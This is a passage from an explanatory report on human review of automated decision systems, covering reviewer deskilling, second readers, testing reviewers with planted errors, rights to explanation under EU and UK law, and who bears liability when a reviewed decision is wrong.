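The interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Laux gives an example of how hard such guidance is to write. Ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the system proposes interviewing four of the men and three of the women. The women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the developer's limit of 80 per cent. A reviewer might flag this, or might decide that three women to four men is fair enough, and a supervisor might agree. The reviewer therefore needs to know both the limit and what the employer wants done when the system breaches it.

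Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that institutions let reviewers justify their overrides and audit those decisions for bias. This would help catch a recruiter who keeps overriding a fair system in favour of people like himself. But it could also make reviewers reluctant to override, as Sterz and colleagues describe, because accepting a biased recommendation would need no explanation. An institution could avoid this by asking reviewers for short reasons for a random sample of both accepted and overridden outputs.

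### Whether reviewers lose their skill

The best-known evidence that using AI may make reviewers less skilled comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark possible growths on the live video. A common measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

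Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked how doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it. They looked back at four Polish centres and compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Sánchez gives the figures:

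| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers said that each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates.

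The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the tool. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Sánchez lists changes over time, differences between the patients and the season as other possible explanations. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rate would have fallen even with no change in the doctors' skill. Chance may also partly explain the larger fall in centres that started with high rates, since an unusually good three months is often followed by a more ordinary three.

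If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively without one, rather than lost their skill. Three months is a short time to forget something learned over 2,000 examinations. Either explanation would mean the same result for a patient examined while the tool is out of order, but a doctor could correct a habit of attention faster than she could relearn a skill.

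This study was the only one in which Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI. The benefit a hospital would weigh against deskilling is also disputed. Randomised trials found that AI raised detection in colonoscopy, but later studies in everyday practice have questioned this, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

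### Where future reviewers would come from

Experienced doctors at least learned their work before the tool arrived. Junior staff often learn by doing the simpler cases, which are also the easiest to automate. If a screening programme uses AI to read routine mammograms, or a university uses it for first marking, the institution saves money at once. But when the experienced reviewers retire years later, their successors will seldom have judged a case by themselves. An employer has even less reason to pay for that training alone if the staff it trains then move elsewhere.

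The first evidence from colonoscopy training does not support the worry about training with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the independent work of doctors who had trained with AI and doctors who had trained conventionally. Those trained with AI did better on measures of quality. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teachers could easily explain the result.

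Both colonoscopy findings could be right, because a tool that marks growths may teach beginners what to look for but lead experts, who already know, to look less carefully. How much juniors learn would then depend on how they use the tool. A junior who examines the image first and then compares her answer with the AI's gets immediate feedback, but she gets little practice in judging if she only approves the AI's answers.

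Stored cases with known answers could replace some of the lost routine work. They can teach faster than real cases, because the trainee learns the right answer at once. They suit reading mammograms better than making probation decisions, where the right answer may never become known.

### Deciding first and asking a second reader

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer keeps a reviewer in practice, but the earlier experiments showed that it can also make her stick to her own mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case for some time before their final decision partly reduced the AI's influence, but also made them like the system less. Recording a judgement first also takes time, so an institution whose reviewers have 50 seconds per case could use it only for a sample.

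A second reader can help or harm, depending on who has the final say. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the system makes 500 errors, and a reviewer corrects 60 per cent of them but wrongly overrides 4 per cent of the correct outputs. Suppose a second reader is equally good and makes mistakes independently of the first.

| Rule for overriding | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overridden | Errors after review |
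|---|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 300 | 380 | 580 |
| Either of two readers can override | 420 | 745 | 825 |
| Both readers must agree to override | 180 | 15 | 335 |

Letting either reader override an output catches the most errors but gives the worst result, because the two readers' wrongful overrides add up. Requiring both to agree gives the best result, even though it catches the fewest errors. It also adds little work, since the second reader needs to see only the 680 outputs that the first wants to override. The institution may still prefer to let either reader act if a missed error does far more harm than a wrongful override.

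In practice, two readers are not fully independent. The same blurred image can mislead both, and the line-up after Robert Williams's face recognition match shows that a second check adds little when it uses the same evidence. A second reader who knows that a colleague has objected may also simply agree, so the second reader should see the case without the first reader's opinion, preferably mixed with other cases.

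### Rotation and changes to the screen

Rotation could mean moving reviewers between tasks during the day, to relieve boredom, or having them do some cases without AI, to keep up their skills. The case for moving reviewers between tasks rests mainly on research into job design, which finds that variety, autonomy and feedback improve motivation. Faas and colleagues apply this research to AI oversight, but their proposals still need testing in workplaces.

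Occasional practice may not be enough to preserve skill. In the Polish study, the 19 doctors performed an average of 34 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after the tool was introduced, but their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, they needed more practice or a different kind. Unassisted work is still useful as a test of skill. The researchers could detect the change only because the centres had continued to do some examinations without AI.

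Changes to the screen can give reviewers better information. Participants in the marking workshops wanted a clear description of their task, a way to understand how the AI decided, a meaningful part in the work and a way to consult colleagues. But information alone may not change decisions. The Joint Research Centre's professionals could see how much weight the system gave to gender and nationality, but they followed the generic system no less often than the fair one.

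A stricter design limits the reviewer's choices. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that return a set of possible answers, built to include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The system decides alone if the set contains one answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. Researchers found that, on certain tasks, people restricted to the set made more accurate decisions than people free to choose any answer. The restriction prevents some mistaken overrides, but it also limits the reviewer's power to intervene. At 95 per cent, the right answer would be missing from the set in about one case in 20, and the reviewer could not supply it.

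### Training with errors, and testing for them

The EU's rules for high-risk systems will require trained overseers, but attending a course does not prove that someone can find errors. Laux describes an employer who hands a reviewer two sheets of paper stating that bias and errors are bad, and then ticks a box. He argues that the employer would have to test the reviewer afterwards to find out whether the instructions worked, and accepts that this is slow and expensive.

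Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who meet a system's errors during training can get better at spotting them later. This seems more promising than general warnings, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course and still followed planted errors. The errors used in training need to resemble those the system makes. A radiologist who practised only on obvious false marks may be no better at noticing a bleed the tool failed to mark.

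An employer can use planted errors as a test too. It adds outputs that it knows to be wrong to a reviewer's normal work and counts how many she catches. Suppose she catches 60 out of 100. Her true rate could be higher or lower, because another 100 errors would give a somewhat different result. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the likely range:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

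Here p is the share caught (0.6), n is the number of planted errors (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval is roughly 50 to 69 per cent. A colleague who caught 50 of 100 might be equally good, so the employer should not rank the two on this evidence. If she had caught 240 of 400 planted errors, the interval would be narrower, at about 55 to 65 per cent.

The test must also include correct outputs, or a reviewer could get full marks by rejecting everything. Suppose she wrongly overrides 16 of 400 correct outputs, or 4 per cent. The same formula gives a range of about 2.5 to 6.4 per cent. If the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and her true catch rate is 60 per cent, her review reduces total errors only if she wrongly overrides less than about 3.2 per cent of correct outputs. That threshold falls within the range, so even after 500 test cases the employer could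 not tell whether her review removed more errors than it added.

Planted errors work best when they are as rare as real ones, because a reviewer who meets one in every few cases will look harder than usual. At one planted error per 100 cases, a test with 100 planted errors takes 10,000 cases. That is 20 working days for someone who reviews 500 cases a day, and 200 days for someone who reviews 50. An employer can pool results from several reviewers to get an answer sooner, which is enough to judge the oversight arrangement as a whole.

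The employer must also keep planted errors from reaching patients or students. The software can do this by withdrawing each test case as soon as the reviewer has decided. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when, and the employer should tell them afterwards which errors they missed. If the employer instead punishes them for each missed error, they have a reason to reject any output they are unsure about, and the extra wrongful overrides would harm the people those decisions affect.

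## Who answers when a reviewed decision is wrong

Suppose a university's scoring system misreads an applicant's transcript and scores her too low, and an admissions officer approves the rejection without opening her file. To correct this, she has to find out that software was involved, get an explanation, and persuade someone with the power to change the decision. If she has lost a year by then, she may also want compensation.

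### Finding out that software was involved

The applicant could quickly prove the error with her transcript, but the email gives her no reason to look for a mistake. Under the GDPR, an organisation that takes a solely automated decision with a significant effect must tell the person about it. UK law has a similar rule. Organisations don't always comply. The ICO found that many employers did not tell job candidates clearly how they used automated decisions, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*.

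These rights depend on the decision being solely automated. If the officer had studied the file and still made the wrong choice, the applicant would have fewer of them. The AI Act will close part of this gap. From December 2027, Article 26(11) will require deployers of listed high-risk systems to tell people when a system makes, or helps make, a decision about them.

| Right | Does it cover decisions that a person properly reviewed? | What the affected person can get |
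|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Not guaranteed | An explanation of how the system used their data |
| EU GDPR, Article 22(3) | No | Human intervention, and a chance to respond and contest |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | No | Information about the decision, plus the same three safeguards |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for most listed high-risk uses | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

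Article 86, headed *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. If that person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must give them "clear and meaningful explanations". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 gives them no right to a new decision.

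The article has large gaps. It covers only the uses listed in the Act's annex, except critical infrastructure, so it leaves out a scan-reading tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Decoded* that it also does not apply where EU or national law restricts the right, or where other EU law already provides it. A piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may therefore add little in practice to the GDPR. That seems too pessimistic for reviewed decisions, because the GDPR offers the least for those.

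It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. The Digital Omnibus later postponed the high-risk rules, but provisions it did not postpone still took effect on that date, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An independent information site's list of the changes, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, does not mention Article 86, which suggests that the article already applies. But a university could argue that its system does not count as high-risk until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

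### When one company scores and another decides

An institution that buys scores from a supplier may be unable to explain them. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *SCHUFA*, the German credit case described earlier. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked the credit bureau SCHUFA to give her information about her score and to delete it. SCHUFA maintained that its contractual partners made the decisions.

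The CJEU (2023) treated the credit scoring itself as the decision because the score played a "determining role". The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On a narrower reading, only the bank would have made a decision, so the company that knew how the score worked would have had no duty to explain it, and the bank generally could not have explained it.

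The court did not say how often a bank must follow a score before the score becomes decisive. A rejected university applicant has a good argument that the supplier must explain her score if the university rejects nearly everyone below the supplier's threshold, but a weaker one if admissions officers often depart from the threshold after reading the files. The court also did not decide whether SCHUFA had acted unlawfully. According to the law firm Michalsons, the court sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

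### What an explanation must contain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, rated her creditworthiness too low. When she asked why, the firm told her it had given certain personal and social data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

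An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman who had been scored needed the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that produced each value. To let her check these, the firm would also have had to list the scores it calculated with the same rule over a year.

The Court of Justice instead held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", concisely and in a form the customer can understand, so that she knows which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The firm must give this explanation even if its system is complicated. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

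The Kentucky risk form described earlier shows what such an explanation could look like, although EU law does not apply there. A defendant with 14 points could learn that a verified local address would have taken two points off and moved him from high to moderate risk. If he does have a local address, he would know which entry to dispute.

Suppliers often argue that their formulas are trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice held that a firm making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person affected may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court applied different law and let the formula stay secret, but required a warning to the judge.

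When a reviewer has really taken part in a decision, she also has to explain it. If the admissions officer rejected an applicant because the applicant's essay was weak, changing the data in the formula would not reveal that reason. The university would need notes that the officer made at the time. An officer who clicked "approve" without reading anything has no reason of her own to give, and any reason she made up later would be misleading.

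The Austrian customer's case also shows that these rights can take years to enforce. A court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025. Even a perfect explanation from the credit firm would not have given her the phone contract, because only the phone company could offer it.

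### What a second reviewer can add

UK law gives people a more direct remedy for solely automated decisions. The ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens while the organisation is making the decision, from human *intervention*, which is a review the affected person requests afterwards. Spot checks do not count as intervention because the person did not ask for them.

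The draft tells organisations to give the second reviewer the original facts and data, any new evidence from the affected person, and the authority to change the decision. The organisation must respond within one month, or within three months if the request is complex or the person has made several requests. For an applicant whose course starts in six weeks, the longer limit could make a successful challenge useless.

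A second reviewer who sees only what the first one saw can add little. Suppose a system makes 100 wrong decisions. In 50 of them, the score and summary on the screen contain a sign of the error, and in the other 50 only the original records do. If a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors detectable from what she sees, a first reviewer who sees only the screen corrects 40. Of the 60 errors left, only 10 are detectable from the same screen.

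If all 60 people ask for a review and an equally good second reviewer sees the same screen, only ten cases will show signs of a mistake, and she will correct eight of them. With the original records, she could correct 48. Even eight may be too high, because whatever misled the first reviewer may also mislead the second.

The person affected by a decision may have the most useful evidence for reviewing it. A rejected applicant knows her real grades, and a defendant knows why he missed court. But they can't provide this evidence unless they know what the system got wrong, so a poor explanation also weakens the review.

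The ICO advises organisations to monitor how often second reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may reveal a faulty system. A low number doesn't necessarily mean the system works well, because it leaves out people who never learned that software was involved or who gave up on challenging the decision.

Because these safeguards apply only when a decision is solely automated, an organisation has an incentive to describe a hurried approval as a review. The applicant could still use the university's ordinary appeals process or ask the university to correct inaccurate data.

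### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish, whose work on Sepsis Watch appears earlier, argues that when a complex automated system fails, people may blame the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

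The fatal Uber crash of March 2018 is a good test of her claim. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the official accident report to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6.0 | The safety driver was looking down |
| 5.6 | The car's system first detected the pedestrian |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
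| 1.5 | It first predicted a collision |
| 0.2 | It began to slow down and warned the driver |
| 0.02 | The driver took the wheel |

Nobody had programmed the system to recognise a pedestrian who crossed the road outside a marked crossing. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without needing the driver to intervene, and Uber expected her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake. The warning left her about as much time before the impact as a person needs to react.

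Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Criminal liability therefore fell entirely on the person closest to the accident, as Elish's theory predicts.

But accident investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against inattention. A fair judgement would hold both the driver and Uber responsible. Uber reached a settlement with members of the victim's family within weeks, so Chiodo and colleagues go too far when they write that the law did not hold the company accountable in any way.

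Other cases fit the theory less well. Patients denied insurance cover sued Cigna and UnitedHealth, and Detroit settled the lawsuit over Robert Williams's wrongful arrest. Lawyers have a reason to sue institutions, which have more money than their employees. A reviewer is probably more likely to face criminal charges, discipline or the loss of a professional licence than to have to pay compensation alone.

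### How mock jurors judge a radiologist

Jurors may blame a doctor more for missing a disease if AI found it. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They asked 1,334 American adults to read about a radiologist being sued by a patient for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

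| | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants judged a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning clearly more harshly than one who had no AI. An AI tool that made the same mistake as the radiologist offered little protection, since the small differences from judgments of the radiologist without AI could easily be due to chance. In the brain bleed case, participants were more lenient when they also learned how often the AI was wrong.

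These results give a radiologist a reason to accept warnings she doubts. If a tool raises many false alarms, accepting them could lead to more needless tests and treatment. The experiment did not test whether jurors would blame her for harm caused by following a false alarm, so it covers only part of her legal risk. The participants also decided after reading a short account, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with each other.

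An earlier experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), included cases where accepting the advice led to harm. About 2,000 American adults judged doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose. When the system advised standard care, participants judged doctors more favorably for accepting the advice. But when it advised departing from standard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave the usual dose got no similar benefit. Both experiments suggest that overriding AI carries a legal risk even when the doctor has a sensible reason.

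### Green's case against requiring human oversight

If a reviewer cannot prevent errors but can be blamed for them, requiring one may do more harm than good. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Crootof and colleagues cite his survey for their count of more than forty such policies. His reasoning runs as follows:

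1. Governments permit the use of algorithms in serious decisions on the condition that people oversee them.
2. People generally cannot do what this condition asks. They follow bad advice, override good advice and do not reliably correct unfairness.
3. The requirement therefore gives a false sense of security and makes flawed systems seem acceptable.
4. It also lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame for failures onto the people who operate the systems.

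Green concludes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should be able to examine this evidence before the agency goes ahead. He calls this a move from human to institutional oversight.

Green's claim about people's abilities is the easiest to test, and it is true of some reviewers but not all. The radiologists in the knee MRI study made the AI's results worse, while the endoscopists improved them. In Michigan's unemployment system, fraud findings were wrong less often when a person had reviewed them, but many were still wrong. This variation supports Green's demand for evidence about each arrangement more than a general claim that oversight fails.

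The claim that oversight makes flawed systems acceptable is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have rejected without it. Chiodo and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. One of them advised more than 25 AI start-ups on ethics and repeatedly heard versions of "This problem would be human error, and not a problem in our technology". Start-ups are not government agencies, but the remark suggests that having a human to blame can make developers less careful.

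Austin Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that if an organisation employed enough people to review decisions and defend them as their own, it would not need automation. This overlooks cases where checking an answer is much quicker than finding it. For example, a reviewer can check a transcript against a grade in seconds, even if ranking 1,000 applicants takes weeks.

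Crootof and colleagues accept that lawmakers often add people carelessly, but they propose a different remedy, which is for the law to regulate the combined system of person and machine, including its technology, its staff and the organisation around them. Lawmakers tend to assume that people will supply whatever the machine lacks, but the combination can also create new problems, such as a reviewer who stops looking for rare errors.

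They point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples. American regulators license the people who operate reactors as well as the reactors themselves, and limit the working hours of train crews. A regulator could likewise approve the scan tool only for a certain screen layout, caseload and level of training. If a hospital then gave its radiologists twice as many scans, it would be outside the terms of the approval, and it would be easier to blame the hospital for the resulting errors.

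The two proposals are compatible, since testing a combined system before use would produce the evidence Green wants. They differ most over what to do before that evidence exists. Green would make the agency wait, which protects people from an unproven system but may leave them with a slower or less accurate human process. Crootof and colleagues take no general position on whether a person or an algorithm should decide.

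### Explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it

Chiodo and colleagues argue that the way people and AI share a task makes errors either easier to explain or easier to blame on someone. They use the *oracle machine*, an idea from the theory of computation. This is a program that can pause and put a question to an outside source, which here is a person. A question is "real" if the answer can change which results are still possible. The number of real questions separates three arrangements:

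- In *trivial monitoring*, the program asks none, and the person can only let it finish or stop it.
- In *endpoint action*, it asks one at the end, and the person's answer is the result.
- In *involved interaction*, it may ask many, and each answer can change what it does next.

If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, the driver's role is trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes, the driver's choice is endpoint action. If the driver and the planner plan the trip together, discussing stops and travel times, that is involved interaction.

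Frequent questions make the process easier to explain, because each reveals something about what the program is doing. An involved lending system might prompt an employee to say whether an applicant's postcode is relevant, and the employee could object at once. But if the loan decision later proves wrong, it may be impossible to tell whether the error came from one of the employee's answers or from the program's response to it. With endpoint action, it is clear who made the final choice, but harder to see how the program reached its recommendation. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable.

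Their examples make the trade-off plausible, but the mathematics does not prove it, because the formal definitions do not include responsibility. A good record of a long exchange can help assign responsibility as well as explain the result, since an investigator could change one answer and run the program again. This works best if the program gives the same response each time, and less well with a person, who might have answered later questions differently.

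The number of questions a person answers also doesn't reliably show how much they contribute. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a fixed list of 20 yes/no questions is mathematically close to one choice among 2²⁰, or about a million, options. Only the list is manageable for a person. Even when it is clear who clicked last, holding that person responsible may be unfair. The admissions officer's name is on the rejection, but the university may have given her too little time to read the file.

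### Who pays

The law does not require anyone to pay compensation merely because a decision was wrong. If a scan tool and a radiologist both miss a bleed and the patient suffers brain damage, the mistake alone does not entitle the patient to compensation.

The patient would usually have to show that the *reviewer* was negligent, meaning her work fell below the standard of a reasonably competent radiologist. If the bleed was so faint that most radiologists would have missed it, the claim may fail. If she was negligent and the hospital employs her, the hospital normally has to pay the damages. In the United States, many radiologists work for separate practices, so the patient may have to sue the radiologist or the practice.

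The *institution* can also be at fault in its own right. It may have ignored reports of missed bleeds, or assigned radiologists more scans than they could read properly. Its records of workloads, training and earlier errors could then be better evidence than the radiologist's memory of one scan.

The *provider* may be liable if the tool was defective. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove that the provider was careless. But if a tool's instructions state that it misses 2 per cent of bleeds, it is not necessarily defective each time it misses one. If the radiologist was not negligent either, the patient may receive no compensation.

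A human reviewer can also help the provider's defence. American courts have long held that makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices can meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. If courts apply this rule to AI, a provider that told radiologists about its tool's weaknesses could argue that it had met its duty to warn.

When several parties are liable, they may have to divide the cost. Suppose an English court awards £100,000 and finds the hospital 70 per cent responsible and the tool's provider 30 per cent. The patient can usually claim the whole sum from the hospital, which then seeks £30,000 from the provider. If their contract caps this claim at £10,000, the hospital pays £90,000. A hospital that agrees to such a cap when it buys the tool takes on much of the risk in advance.

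Chiodo and colleagues suggest another approach for cases where nobody can identify the cause. British courts faced this problem when workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. The courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk, and sometimes divided the damages in proportion to how long each had exposed the worker. Parliament changed the rule in 2006 so that a worker could claim the full amount from one employer, which could then seek contributions from the others.

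Applied to AI, this approach could make a hospital pay damages for overworking reviewers and a provider pay for biased training data, even if nobody could prove which caused a particular error. It would also protect reviewers from carrying all the blame, though Chiodo and colleagues would make an exception for malicious or seriously negligent ones. But it is harder to compare the effects of a heavy caseload and a biased dataset than to compare years of asbestos exposure. Courts made the asbestos rule for cases where medical science could not identify the source of the disease, and they might be reluctant to extend it to AI systems that experts can test.

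People who suffer no physical injury may find it harder to get compensation. The Product Liability Directive does not cover the rejected applicant's lost university place. She could claim under the GDPR if the university broke that regulation and harmed her as a result, but an honest mistake by an officer who read the file properly might not qualify. If an American judge wrongly keeps a defendant in jail because of a mistaken risk score, the defendant usually cannot claim damages from the judge, because judges are immune. His best remedy is to have a court review the detention while he is still in jail.
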